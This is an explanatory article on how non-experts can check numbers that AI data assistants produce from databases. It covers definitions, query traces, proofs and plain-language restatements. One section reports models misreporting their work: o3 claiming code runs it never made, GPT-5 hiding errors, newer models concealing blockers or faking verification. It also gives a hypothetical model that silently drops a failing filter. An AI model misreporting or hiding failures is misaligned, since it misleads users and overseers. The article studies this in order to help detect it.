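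These savings depend on a simulated user that always recognises the reading it means, whereas the woman in Porto Claro might look at 235 and 270 and not know which to use. Xu and colleagues tested reconstructions of the products based on documentation, not the products themselves. On AMBROSIA, the method still missed at least one reading for more than half of the ambiguous questions, so a reply with two numbers may leave out a third.

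The list of answers can also get long. Each test had one open choice, but "hotels in Porto Claro" has at least two, which give four possible results. A third choice, such as whether to include the surrounding villages, would raise that to eight, twice the method's limit of four readings.

### Doing the same by hand

A user whose software gives only one answer can copy the method. Before asking for any number, she can ask the software to list what "hotels" could mean in this database. She can then ask for the number for each meaning in a separate, full question. If the list includes aparthotels, she learns about them even if she didn't know the word.

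Typing "How many hotels are there in Porto Claro? Count aparthotels as hotels." is safer than replying "with aparthotels, please" and relying on the conversation so far. Many assistants rewrite such a follow-up into a new self-contained question before they answer it, and details can get lost. Xu and colleagues compared this with keeping the original request word for word and adding one sentence that settles the choice. The models answered 80.7% of the extended requests correctly, and 10.5 percentage points fewer when a model had merged the request and the addition into one new question. The merged version usually kept the user's choice but dropped something else, such as a formula or a column.

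No one has yet measured how well people do with this. One of the next steps Xu and colleagues list is to study how analysts act on a reported choice.

### Agreeing on a definition in advance

If many people ask about hotels, the tourist office could define the official count once, so that each person doesn't have to decide what a hotel is. It could decide to include only open hotels, count each one once and leave out aparthotels. It could also record that "Pto. Claro" means Porto Claro. An analyst would write these rules as a query, a colleague would check it, and the office would use it for every later question about the number of hotels.

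Companies call a collection of such definitions a semantic layer. Snowflake's *The Agent Context Layer for Trustworthy Data Agents* describes metric definitions, each with its filters, joins and formulas, that are stored in one place and used by all of a company's agents. An agent asked about "revenue" then has to use one particular definition, with the right filters.

In the version that dbt Labs sells, the language model picks a metric, such as the number of hotels, and the dimensions to apply, such as the city, instead of writing SQL. A conventional program called MetricFlow then builds the query from the stored definition. dbt Labs says that the query is guaranteed to be correct if the model picks correctly, and that the same selection always leads to the same calculation. But the system can answer only questions covered by the stored definitions. If the office has defined hotels but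 not rooms, the system can't answer a question about four-bed rooms.

The guarantee depends on the definition being right. Suppose the office remembers the duplicates and the closed hotels but forgets the abbreviated spelling. The approved count is then 210 instead of 235, and everyone who asks gets 210. A user won't discover the error by asking again or comparing notes with a colleague, because the answers will all match. But the first person to notice the missing 25 hotels can have the definition corrected for everyone.

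Xu and colleagues point out that a semantic layer settles the choices its authors foresaw, usually which formula to use and what to count. It is less likely to settle a choice that depends on the individual request, such as whether a list of the ten largest hotels should have eleven entries when two tie for tenth place.

OpenAI's data agent has a looser arrangement. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reports that the in-house version has staff descriptions of the tables and a memory that carries corrections from one session to the next. The version that OpenAI began selling in September 2026 gathers context from the customer's connected tools when a question comes in and doesn't build its own lasting layer of context. A customer that wants "hotel" to mean one thing would therefore have to keep the definition in one of those tools. OpenAI has published no accuracy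 figure for the product.

### The rules nobody wrote down

The largest gain from definitions reported so far comes from *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026), which tested an AI agent on a company's own sales and marketing data. Sikaria's team collected 107 questions that colleagues had asked, such as how much potential business a conference had influenced. For each question, they ran a correct query on a frozen copy of the data and checked the result against a dashboard the company already trusted. They then put the questions to the agent more than 150 times, changing only the background information it received.

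Given only the table definitions, the agent answered the conference question with a figure 4.4 times too high. The marketing staff knew three rules that the tables don't contain. They count each customer company once, no matter how many of its people came. They leave out deals that began before the event, and they ignore people who registered but didn't show up. The first rule prevents the kind of repeated counting that turned 240 hotels into 9,600. The other two are business decisions, and a newcomer who writes perfect SQL could easily decide differently.

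Over all 107 questions, the agent scored 32% with table definitions alone. Documentation, semantic views the team wrote by hand, and an ontology (a formal map of the business's concepts) raised the score to 44% at most. The agent scored 83% with metric definitions that software had extracted from the analysts' past queries and checked against the data. The difference was greatest on the 61 questions that needed a join, where the score rose from 11% to 82%.

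The agent also scored higher when it received the metric definitions as SQL (84%) than when it received the same logic in English (75%). The whole gap came from questions with joins. With an English rule such as "count each account once", the model still has to work out how to do that across several tables.

Sikaria has a commercial interest in this result. He has written for the blog of the software company Atlan as a member of its staff, and his report appeared in Atlan's newsletter, *Context & Chaos*. Atlan's *Context Components · Semantic Layer* advertises definitions generated from a customer's existing dashboards and past queries. That is close to the method that did best, and customers might otherwise use the hand-built alternatives that did badly.

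The design has several strengths: code graded the answers, counts had to match exactly, and a refusal counted as a miss. But many of the questions came from dashboards or earlier requests to analysts, and the winning definitions came mainly from queries that analysts had run. Some of those queries may have answered the same questions. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can reuse a company's past decisions, but weaker evidence that it would do as well on a question nobody there has asked before.

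Other tests also found gains, though smaller than Sikaria's 51 percentage points. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* presents a benchmark of 100 questions about retail data and concludes that a stronger model won't make up for missing definitions. It cites a gain of 15 points in a test by dbt Labs and one of 20 points on BIRD when models receive the benchmark's written hints. Because Cube and dbt Labs sell semantic layers and BIRD's makers don't, the BIRD result is probably the most reliable estimate of how much written background knowledge helps.

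### Who does the checking now

An approved definition moves most of the check from the user to a data team. This is an improvement because the people who decide what counts as a hotel can read the query and know that some of their colleagues abbreviate "Porto". They also have to check each definition only once. The user no longer has to judge SQL, but she has to rely on people she may never have met. Atlan's product attaches an owner, a version and a set of tests to each definition, so she at least has someone to ask.

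The data team can't check in advance whether the model will pick the right definition for a new question. Even in Sikaria's best setup, the agent missed 18 of the 107 questions, and a user would not have known which. It helps if the reply names the definition used, so the user can see whether the number is the official hotel count or something the model put together because no definition fitted.

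She also has to decide whether the official definition suits her purpose, because the tourist office had its own reasons for leaving out aparthotels. The breakfast supplier can use the figure of 235, but the conference organiser still has to ask for the 35 that the office left out.

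## Confirm that the number came from a query that ran

With a good definition, the query for Porto Claro returns 235. But the user sees only the model's sentence, and the number in it may not have come from that query.

### How a reply and a query come apart

Sometimes the model gives a number without running a query. If a travel website in its training data listed 180 hotels in Porto Claro, the model can answer 180 from memory. It can also repeat a number from earlier in the conversation, even if the office has added hotels since.

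A model can also describe a calculation it never made. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, Transluce, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code in tests where it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. One possible explanation in the paper is that o3 loses access to its earlier reasoning when the next message arrives, so it has to make up an account of where the number came from. If that is right, asking a model whether it really ran a query gives the user little evidence either way.

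A failed step can also vanish from the reply. Suppose the model tries to leave out closed hotels with this line:

```sql
AND state = 'open'
```

The column's name is `status`, so the database engine rejects the query. The model should correct the name. If it deletes the line instead, the next query runs and returns 240, and the reply reads "There are 240 hotels in Porto Claro." The user would have known from the error message that something was wrong, but the message went only to the model.

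AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming. It summarises an experiment in which Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a program that referred to a column missing from the data. GPT-4 handled this correctly in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, while the newer GPT-5 gave a plausible but wrong fix every time. One hypothesis is that the newer models learned from whether users accepted their suggestions. People who can't check code will tend to accept whatever runs, so their approval could teach a model to hide errors.

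GPT-5 is now an old model, and later ones have improved, though not steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks that test whether a model misreports its work, for example by stating that it had verified something when it hadn't. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the search tool was unavailable for a task that would normally need it, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't show how often a user would meet the problem, because OpenAI picked the coding tasks to provoke it and ran both tests without the instructions its own products use to prevent it.

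OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that these two models, released in November 2026, failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessors in two of the company's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so the same model may report more or less honestly depending on the software around it.

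The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doesn't find this reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

### How 240 rows become 100 hotels

A reply can also be wrong when every query ran and the model hid nothing. Suppose the model lists the hotels instead of having the database count them:

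```sql
SELECT name
FROM properties
WHERE type = 'hotel' AND city = 'Porto Claro';
```

The database finds 240 rows, but the tool that passes them to the model may leave some out, because long results are slow and expensive for a model to process. In the tests by Venkat and Anjali, for instance, the limit is 100 rows. If the Porto Claro tool has the same limit and gives no warning, the model receives 100 names, counts them correctly and writes "There are 100 hotels in Porto Claro."

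The user has some chance of catching this error, because a count of exactly 100 is suspicious. She can ask the same question about a larger city. If that count is also 100, the tool probably returns at most 100 results.

The limit is harder to notice with other questions. Suppose the user asks how many hotels have a pool, and the correct answer is 60 of the 240 rows. If the model counts them by reading the list, it can only find those in the first 100 rows. It would find 25 if the hotels with pools were spread evenly through the table, and the user would have no reason to suspect a cut-off from that number. If the table lists the oldest hotels first, and those rarely have pools, the count could be much lower.

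The remedy is to count in the database. A query with `COUNT(*)` returns a single row, which a limit of 100 can't shorten. The tool should also give the model a message showing how many rows it left out, such as "showing 100 of 240 rows". A user can't add that message, but she can ask the software to count in the database instead of from a list.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec asks its models to express uncertainty where it matters, to state their assumptions when they go ahead with an unclear request, and not to mislead people by leaving out information that would change their understanding. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, including being honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made.

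Neither document covers hotel counts, but together they say a good deal about what the reply should contain. Take the case in which the model dropped the faulty `state` line. It should first look up the right column name and try again. If it can't get the filter to work, the failure belongs in the reply, because it changes what the number means. So does the decision to leave out aparthotels, if the model has seen that they have a type of their own. And if it hasn't looked for duplicates, it shouldn't present the number of rows as the number of hotels. A reply that meets these rules can still be short:

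> The table has 240 hotel entries for Porto Claro. They include closed hotels, because my attempt to filter those out failed. I left out aparthotels and didn't check for duplicates.

This gives the same number as "There are 240 hotels in Porto Claro" but is much more useful, because the user now knows what to ask next. A standard warning such as "AI can make mistakes" meets none of these rules, since it is equally true of every answer.

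But even an honest model can report only the information it has. The reply doesn't mention the 25 hotels listed under "Pto. Claro" because the model had no information about them. The rules are also only goals, and OpenAI's had been public for well over a year when GPT-6.2 became worse at mentioning obstacles.

### Match the number to the trace

If the user can see the trace, which is a log of the queries the system ran and what each returned, she doesn't have to rely on the model's honesty. She doesn't need to read SQL to check the number. If the reply gives 240, she can look for 240 in the results.

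The log has to come from the software that ran the queries. The model can write a query and a table of results in its reply without running anything. After the o3 case, neither should count as evidence that a query ran.

Software can make the comparison automatically. Venkat and Anjali describe a rule that takes each number in the main parts of a written answer and looks for a match among the returned cells and the row counts. It allows for rounding. If x is the number in the reply, d is how many decimals it has and c is a value in the trace, the two match when

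|x − c| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

If the database returns an average of 23.3871 rooms per hotel, "23.4" passes because it differs by 0.0129 and the rule allows a difference of 0.05. Each number is also compared with every cell multiplied by 100, so "83%" matches 0.83. The rule skips numbers that appear in the question and the whole numbers from 1 to 5.

To test the rule, Venkat and Anjali planted a wrong number in each of 60 correct answers. The rule caught all 60, and the system withheld them all. Before the answers were altered, the system's other checks had withheld 40% of them and let the other 36 through.

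The result is strong, but the test is easy because a number changed at random will rarely appear in the trace. According to Venkat and Anjali, models rarely invent a number and far more often pick the wrong column or definition, then do the arithmetic correctly.

Here is how the rule would treat several replies about Porto Claro:

| Reply | In the trace | Does it pass? | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
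| "180 hotels", from memory | A cell with 240 | No | No |
| "240 hotels", from the original query | A cell with 240 | Yes | No |
| "100 hotels", from the shortened list | 100 rows, if the log counts only the rows shown | Yes | No |
| "235 hotels", from the corrected query | A cell with 235 | Yes | Yes |
| "270 with aparthotels, 35 more than without" | Cells with 270 and 235 | No, because of the 35 | Yes |

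The shortened list passes because the trace contains the same mistake as the reply. If the trace recorded that the database found 240 rows, the rule would flag the 100. The rule can therefore catch this error only if whoever builds the tool has it record the full row count.

The last reply is correct but fails the check because the model did the subtraction itself. Letting the database do all the arithmetic would avoid the false alarm and remove a step where the model could make an error.

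An invented number can also match by chance. If the trace lists hotels with their `property_id` and one ID is 180, the invented "180 hotels" would pass. Longer lists make this more likely. A person looking at the trace would notice that 180 is an ID, not a count, but the rule compares only values. Builders can avoid the problem by having the software copy the count from the result into the sentence, so that the model never types it.

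The rule also doesn't cover the words around a number. The model in Venkat and Anjali's study had production instructions to enrich its answers with comparisons and interpretation. As a result, 23.8% of the BIRD answers included commentary that the data didn't support, such as a remark that a superpower "appears frequently" when the model had seen only a single count. Answers with unsupported commentary were right about as often as the rest, so an exaggerated remark is a real fault but not a reason to doubt the count.

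The most serious gap in the rule is that a number can pass even if the query was wrong. Venkat and Anjali describe a system that holds a government organisation's records of hazardous materials. When asked how much water the organisation had used, the system added up the recorded weight of stored products that list water as an ingredient. The tables existed, and the reported number was in the results. But the records of what staff had taken out of storage were in other tables, which the system used only after an expert had defined "usage" for it. Matching the number to the trace would have confirmed that the system had calculated it, even though it didn't measure how much water was used.

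### Prove that the query ran

A trace is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. This hardly matters inside the tourist office, where a colleague with access to the database can run the query again and compare the results. It matters more when the person who needs the number isn't allowed to see the data. For example, an outside company might run the database for the office, and a hotel association might want to be sure of the count even though the records are confidential.

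A zero-knowledge proof can convince the association that the company ran the query correctly without revealing any rows. For a count, it could work like this:

1. Before handing over the data, the office publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the whole table. In practice, nobody can find a different table that fits the same code.
2. The company turns every text value into a number. For each row i, it takes the difference dᵢ between the row's type and the number that stands for "hotel". It then has to find a mark uᵢ and a helper number wᵢ for which uᵢ = 1 − dᵢwᵢ and uᵢdᵢ = 0. If the row is a hotel, dᵢ is 0 and the first equation makes the mark 1. If it isn't, the second equation makes the mark 0.
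3. The company does the same for the city, which gives a second mark, vᵢ. The product uᵢvᵢ is 1 for hotels in Porto Claro and 0 for everything else, so adding up the products over all rows gives the count.
4. The company produces a proof that it knows a table that fits the commitment, satisfies all the equations and gives a sum of 240. The association checks the proof using only the commitment, the query and the number.

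If the company skipped a row or changed a mark, the equations would no longer hold and the proof would almost certainly fail.

Researchers have extended this approach to joins, sorting and other common operations. In *ZKSQL* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the two sides exchange messages while they build the proof. *PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2025) produces a single proof that anyone can check later. The company Space and Time has published the code for a similar system, Proof of SQL. Producing a proof takes much more computing than running the query, so it makes sense mainly where the two sides have reason to distrust each other.

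The proof covers only the query as written and the table as committed, so it won't show whether a hotel is missing from the table. The company could prove that the original query returns 240, that the corrected one returns 235, or even that the one with the faulty join returns 9,600. The association would still have to find out which query counts hotels.

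## Read the query restated in plain language

A trace or a proof shows that a query ran, but the user in Porto Claro still can't read the query. She needs a restatement, a description in plain language of what the query computes, so she can compare it with what she meant to ask.

The idea is almost as old as the relational database. In 1974, Edgar Codd, the IBM researcher who proposed keeping data in linked tables, described a system called Rendezvous for people who use databases only occasionally. It would restate the user's question in more exact English and search the data only after the user agreed to the restatement.

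*DBMSs Should Talk Back Too* (Ioannidis and Simitsis, 2009) argues that database software that accepts questions in ordinary language should also be able to reply in it. One of its examples is a query that joins a table of employees to a table of departments and then to the employees again. Few people could read the query at a glance, but anyone can understand its restatement, "Find the names of employees who make more than their managers".

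One paper recommends that a restatement be both accurate and quick to understand, but warns that achieving both is very difficult. In its example, the query defines an employee's manager as the head of the department, but the restatement uses only the phrase "their managers." Someone who reports to a team leader could easily misread it. Mentioning department heads would fix this but make the sentence longer.

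### Which mistakes the user can spot

Here is a restatement of the original Porto Claro query:

> Count the rows in the table "properties" where type is "hotel" and city is "Porto Claro".

The clumsy version lists both conditions and makes clear that the database counted rows. "Count the hotels in Porto Claro" would be more elegant, but it only repeats her question.

The table below lists the mistakes from the earlier versions of the query, with the wording she would see for each:

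| Mistake | Wording in the restatement | Can she spot it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts 18 closed hotels | No mention of status | Yes, if she thinks of closed hotels |
| Counts 12 hotels twice | "Count the rows" | Only if she knows that a hotel can have two rows |
| Misses 25 hotels under "Pto. Claro" | "city is 'Porto Claro'" | No |
| Leaves out 35 aparthotels | "type is 'hotel'" | Only if she knows that there are other types |
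| Counts each hotel once per room | "Combine each property with each of its rooms, then count the rows" | Probably |
| Drops open hotels with a blank status | "status is not 'closed'" | No |

The restatement is accurate in every row of this table. The condition on the city looks right whether or not some records abbreviate the name, so the user can't tell from it whether the query misses any hotels. The last mistake is even harder to see, because "status is not 'closed'" sounds as if it includes hotels with a blank status, but the query leaves them out.

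She can discover the closed hotels only by noticing that a condition is missing from the restatement. A wrong condition such as "city is 'Monte Alvo'" is easy to spot because it conflicts with her question, but a missing condition leaves her nothing to compare. It therefore helps to write down what she expects before she reads the restatement. She might list a hotel, in Porto Claro, open for business, and counted once. When she checks her list against the restatement, she will find no match for the last two items.

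A complete restatement lists every filter in the query, so it can help the user catch the most common kind of mistake, a wrong filter. Liu and colleagues attributed 45% of the model errors they examined to wrong filters.

### How a grammar writes the restatement

Berant and colleagues ran an early test of whether restatements help people without technical training. Their system answers questions about single tables from Wikipedia. A program called a parser builds each query from small pieces by following grammar rules. The team attached an English phrase to every rule, so the parser writes the restatement as it builds the query.

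For the question about when Greece last held the Olympics, it works like this:

1. The parser selects the rows for Greece. The phrase is "rows where value of column Country is Greece".
2. It takes the years from those rows. The phrase grows to "values in column Year in rows where value of column Country is Greece".
3. It takes the latest year, which puts "maximum of" in front.

Each phrase is paired with a piece of the query, so the sentence can't include a condition that the query lacks. Berant and colleagues admit that the result is awkward, but they found that naming the columns and rows makes the meaning clearer. The Porto Claro restatement in this style would be "the number of rows where value of column type is hotel and also where value of column city is Porto Claro".

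Reading seven such sentences takes time, so the system also marks the table itself. It uses provenance, the record of which cells a result came from, at three levels:

- **Output:** the cells that form the result, or from which the database calculates it. The system colours them.
- **Execution:** the output cells plus any others the query used along the way, such as those that met a condition. The system puts a frame around them.
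- **Columns:** every cell in the columns that the query uses. The system gives them a light background.

Each level includes the one before it. Suppose someone asks how many more medals Fiji won than Tonga. The totals, 130 and 20, are coloured, the two countries' names are framed, and the rest of the two columns has a light background. A reader can see at once that the system compared the right countries and used total medals instead of, for example, gold medals.

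In the Porto Claro table, the `type` and `city` columns would have a light background and the `status` column would have no marking. This gives the user a second chance to notice that the query ignores whether a hotel is open.

Highlighted cells can't replace the restated query, because different queries can highlight the same cells. Berant and colleagues show a table of footballers in which "more than 4" games and "at least 5 and also less than 17" games select the same cells, so the user can tell the two queries apart only by their wording.

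A table with thousands of rows doesn't fit on a screen, so for large tables the system shows as few as three. One row contributed to the output, one was used only in an intermediate step, and one did neither but has values in the same columns. For Porto Claro, these could be the Hotel Miramar, a hotel in Monte Alvo and a guesthouse in Monte Alvo. A hotel listed under "Pto. Claro" would be in the same group as the Monte Alvo hotel, because it meets the condition on type but not the one on city. The user would see the odd spelling only if the system picked one of the 25 rows that contain it.

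### How well people chose

Berant and colleagues recruited 35 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and gave each of them 20 questions. For each question, the workers saw the parser's seven best candidate queries in random order, each shown as a restatement with a highlighted table. They had to mark the right one or choose "None". This made 700 trials on 405 different questions, as some questions went to more than one worker.

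In 78.4% of the trials, the worker either found a right query or recognised that there was none. Non-experts who saw only the formal queries failed to identify the right ones. The table shows how often each way of choosing led to a right query:

| Who chooses the query | Right queries in 700 trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The parser | 260 | 37.1% |
| The worker | 312 | 44.6% |
| The worker, or the parser if the worker chose "None" | 341 | 48.7% |
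| Someone who always finds a right query among the seven | 392 | 56% |

The workers did better than the parser, but the overall scores don't show how often they accepted a wrong query. In the 392 trials with a right query on the list, they picked it 80% of the time. In the other 308, all seven candidates were wrong. The overall success rate of 78.4% implies that workers rejected all of them in about 237 trials and accepted a wrong query in about 71, or 23%.

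The fallback in the third row of the table returns the parser's first choice when a worker rejects every candidate, and this improves the benchmark score. It recovered the right query in 29 trials where the worker had wrongly rejected it. But it also returned a wrong query in each of the roughly 237 trials where the worker had correctly rejected everything. Withholding an answer earns no credit on a benchmark, but a person who has just rejected seven wrong queries is better off with no number than with a number from one of them.

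A second comparison tested the highlights by giving ten workers restatements with highlights and another ten only restatements. The average time for 20 questions was 16.2 minutes with highlights and 24.7 without. The medians were closer, at 16.6 and 20.7 minutes, so a few slow workers account for part of the difference in averages. Both groups got the same number of questions right.

Restatements are particularly useful when a wrong query returns the right answer. For example, one table lists a football team's seasons, and the question is when the team last played in the USL A-League. A correct query takes the latest year in which the league was the A-League and returns 2004. A wrong query finds the seasons with the highest value in the Open Cup column and takes the earliest. It also returns 2004, because the team reached the fourth round of that cup in both 2004 and 2005.

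Looking up the team's history would confirm the answer but not reveal the faulty query. Reading the restatements side by side makes the mistake obvious, because one is about the league and the other is about the cup.

The difference also matters for training, because a parser trained only on questions and answers gets credit for both queries. Berant and colleagues therefore asked people who couldn't write queries to choose the right ones for 2,068 questions, and accepted a query only if at least two of three people had marked it as right. When trained on 1,650 of these questions, the parser produced the right query 41.8% of the time with answers alone and 49.8% of the time with the chosen queries.

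### Restatements that the user can edit

Choosing from a list works only if the list contains a correct query, and in 44% of the trials it didn't. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, a tool that lets the user correct the restatement and then changes the query to match.

STEPS splits the SQL query into its clauses, such as `FROM`, `WHERE` and `SELECT`. It puts them in the order in which the database carries them out, then translates each one by fixed rules. `SELECT` becomes "Return", for example, and `ORDER BY` becomes "Sort the records based on". The Porto Claro query would look roughly like this:

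1. In the table properties.
2. Keep the records where type is hotel and city is Porto Claro.
3. Return the number of records.

The user can change, delete or add a step. If she replaces "Porto Claro" with "Monte Alvo", a simple rule makes the same replacement in the SQL. If she adds "Keep only the records where status is open", a language model turns the new sentence into a SQL clause, and the software merges it with the existing conditions. The rest of the query stays the same, so a correction is less likely to introduce a mistake elsewhere.

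In Porto Claro, the added step would produce the partly repaired count of 222, which is further from 235 than the original 240. The new restatement would contain every condition she had thought of, so she would probably accept it. Editing makes the query match her understanding of the data, and she doesn't know about the duplicates or the abbreviated city name.

Tian and colleagues first tested STEPS with a simulated user who finds every mistake and describes each correction clearly. The share of queries that matched the reference rose from 57.6% to 97.9%. They present 97.9% as an upper limit because real users overlook mistakes.

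They then tested it against two older tools with 24 people, 10 of whom had never used SQL. One older tool, MISP, asks the user multiple-choice questions. The other, DIY, explains the query in steps but offers only drop-down menus for corrections. Each person had 10 minutes per tool to solve eight tasks from the Spider benchmark.

A follow-up tool, SQLucid, adds two features to the editable steps. When the user points at a column name in a step, the software highlights that column in the database, and when she clicks on a step, it shows the result up to that point. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, compared it with the same two older tools in a study with 30 people. The table gives the results of both studies:

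| Study | Tool | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Share of completed tasks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS, 24 people | MISP | 3.0 | 57% |
| | DIY | 5.4 | 68% |
| | STEPS | 6.7 | 86% |
| SQLucid, 30 people | MISP | 3.0 | 56% |
| | DIY | 5.4 | 67% |
| | SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% |

The two studies may share some participants or data, so it is safer to count them as one confirmation. Their results for the older tools are almost identical, and both papers quote a participant labelled P12 making nearly the same remark about learning SQL.

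With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL solved an average of 5.4 tasks correctly, almost as many as the 5.9 solved by people who wrote it fluently. This is the best evidence here that someone like the user in Porto Claro could find and correct mistakes through a restatement.

Users still accepted many wrong queries. SQLucid's first query was right in 48% of the tasks. If that also holds for the completed tasks, and users left the right queries alone, then in every 100 completed tasks they repaired about 37 of the 52 wrong queries and accepted the other 15, or almost three in ten. Workers in Berant and colleagues' study accepted a similar share when every candidate was wrong.

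Users were also very confident, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7. The study doesn't compare their confidence in right and wrong queries, so they may also have been confident in the 15% that were wrong.

A smaller study with eight people removed SQLucid's extra features one at a time. Participants completed an average of 4.9 tasks with plain editable text and got 81.6% of them right, compared with 6.4 tasks and 84.3% with both features. As in the study of highlighted tables, visual aids mainly helped people work faster.

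### Mistakes that remain after a careful reading

One of SQLucid's developers used it for 100 tasks to see how well an experienced user could do, and solved 89. Five of the failures were misunderstandings. In one, the task was about French citizens, and the final query looked for "French" in the citizenship column, where the database has "France". This is the same kind of mistake as "Pto. Claro", and the developer made it despite knowing the tool well and having looked at the data first.

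An example in the SQLucid paper has a subtler problem. Alice, a social scientist, asks which airport sent the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. The software produces two linked queries. The first finds that destination, and the second finds the airport with the most flights to it.

Alice notices that the first query covers only January, in any year. She changes the step to cover January through March 2022. After reading the new explanation, she is convinced the result is right. But the second query has no date condition, so it counts flights to that destination from the entire table. If Alice wants only flights in that quarter, as her question suggests, she may have the wrong airport.

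The explanation is accurate and shows every step. Alice finds the wrong month because she can read the word "January", but neither she nor the surrounding text mentions the date missing from the second query.

### Two studies that found no benefit

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested three tools on wrong queries that text-to-SQL models had written for Spider questions. The tools were DIY, one that drew the query as a diagram, and MISP's chat. In a fourth condition, participants edited the SQL directly. The 26 participants ranged from beginners to experienced SQL users. The study extends a 2023 paper by the same group.

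| Method | Share of queries repaired correctly |
|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% |
| Diagram | 60% |
| Chat (MISP) | 53% |

Chance could easily have produced the differences (p = 0.82), and the tools didn't save time either. Still, 13 of the 26 participants ranked the step-by-step explanations as the most useful method. Most participants found them effective for locating a mistake, but half thought they didn't help to repair it. The menus could replace a column name but couldn't add a missing condition. In Porto Claro, a user could have realised that the query ignores `status` but would have had no menu for fixing it.

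The way the researchers sorted the results may also have hidden a small benefit. When participants ignored the assigned tool and edited the SQL themselves, the researchers counted their work as direct editing. Experts did this most often. They used the step-by-step tool for 53% of the queries where it was available, while beginners used it for 86%. The experts' good results may therefore have raised the score for direct editing.

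Koops (2022), in *Building Interactive Text-to-SQL Systems*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a simpler aid that used matching colours to link words in a question to columns in the tables. The 284 participants, who didn't know SQL, saw questions about a database of dog kennels, along with answers that were sometimes wrong. They had to decide whether each answer was right and give a reason. Half of them saw the colours.

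The colours made no difference. The average score was 0.35 with them and 0.36 without (p = 0.849), and both groups took a little under two minutes per question. The group with colours scored slightly lower on counting questions (0.29 compared with 0.35), but Koops didn't design the study to test this.

The scores are low because Koops required a correct reason as well as a correct verdict. People gave the right yes-or-no verdict about 70% of the time, but about half of those verdicts came with a wrong or incomplete reason, which lowered the score to 35%. One person accepted an average because they assumed a computer knows how to calculate averages. Another accepted one because the number looked very precise.

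The scoring was strict, and some planted mistakes were minor, such as an extra column that many people would consider harmless. Still, anyone who measures only verdicts will overestimate how well people understand what they are approving.

### Why the results differ

The colours in Koops's study show which columns the system used, but not what it did with them. In the Porto Claro example, "hotels" would match the `type` column and "Porto Claro" the `city` column. Both matches would look correct, but nothing on the screen would show that the database counted rows or that it included closed hotels. Berant and colleagues' highlights came with a sentence that described the calculation.

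The workers also had an easier task because they compared seven candidate queries. A reader who sees "Lake Erie" in one restatement and "Lake Superior" in the next knows what to check against the question, but a reader with only one restatement has to think of the alternatives herself. The gain from 37.1% to 44.6% therefore doesn't show how well she would judge the single query that most assistants offer.

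Every query in Ning and colleagues' study was wrong, so it didn't test whether people can tell right queries from wrong ones. It tested repairs, and the result probably reflects the menus more than the explanations. DIY explains queries in steps, as STEPS and SQLucid do, yet it reached only 67% or 68% in the later studies. The plain-text version of SQLucid reached 81.6% without visual aids. The main difference is that its users could rewrite a step in their own words.

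The later studies had no group without a tool. They compared STEPS and SQLucid with two tools that had done no better than direct editing in the study by Ning and colleagues. The results show that editable steps work better than menus and multiple-choice questions. For people who don't know SQL, a more useful comparison would be with asking the question again in more detail, and the studies don't show how much a restatement improves on that.

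### When a model writes the restatement

Most people who ask for an explanation today will get one from a language model. The explanation will read more smoothly than a sentence built by rules, and it can summarise a long query. Berant and colleagues concede that their restatements of complex queries become quite long. A clause-by-clause translation of a query of more than 180 lines, like the one OpenAI's engineers showed, could be as tiring to read as the SQL.

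The drawback is that the model has also seen the question. Suppose it wrote the original Porto Claro query, which has no condition on `status`, and the user asks what the query does. It might reply:

> This counts all hotels currently operating in Porto Claro.

That describes what she wanted, but the query also counts closed hotels. No restatement would have been better, because this one makes her trust a number she should doubt. A rule-based restatement couldn't include "currently operating", because nothing in the query corresponds to it. Tian and colleagues give this reason for using rule-based explanations in SQLucid, but they don't measure how often a model's explanation would be wrong.

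Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of an unfaithful one in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of trials. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and left everything else the same, it still chose the woman in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

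A more recent study gives a more favourable picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on yes-or-no decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Another model then had to predict what the first would decide in a slightly different case, once with the first model's explanation and once without. If explanations are faithful, they should improve the predictions. The team measured the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

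gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, for example, the gain is 6 of the 30 possible points, or 20%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. A model's explanations seem to contain some information about its reasons that other models' explanations lack.

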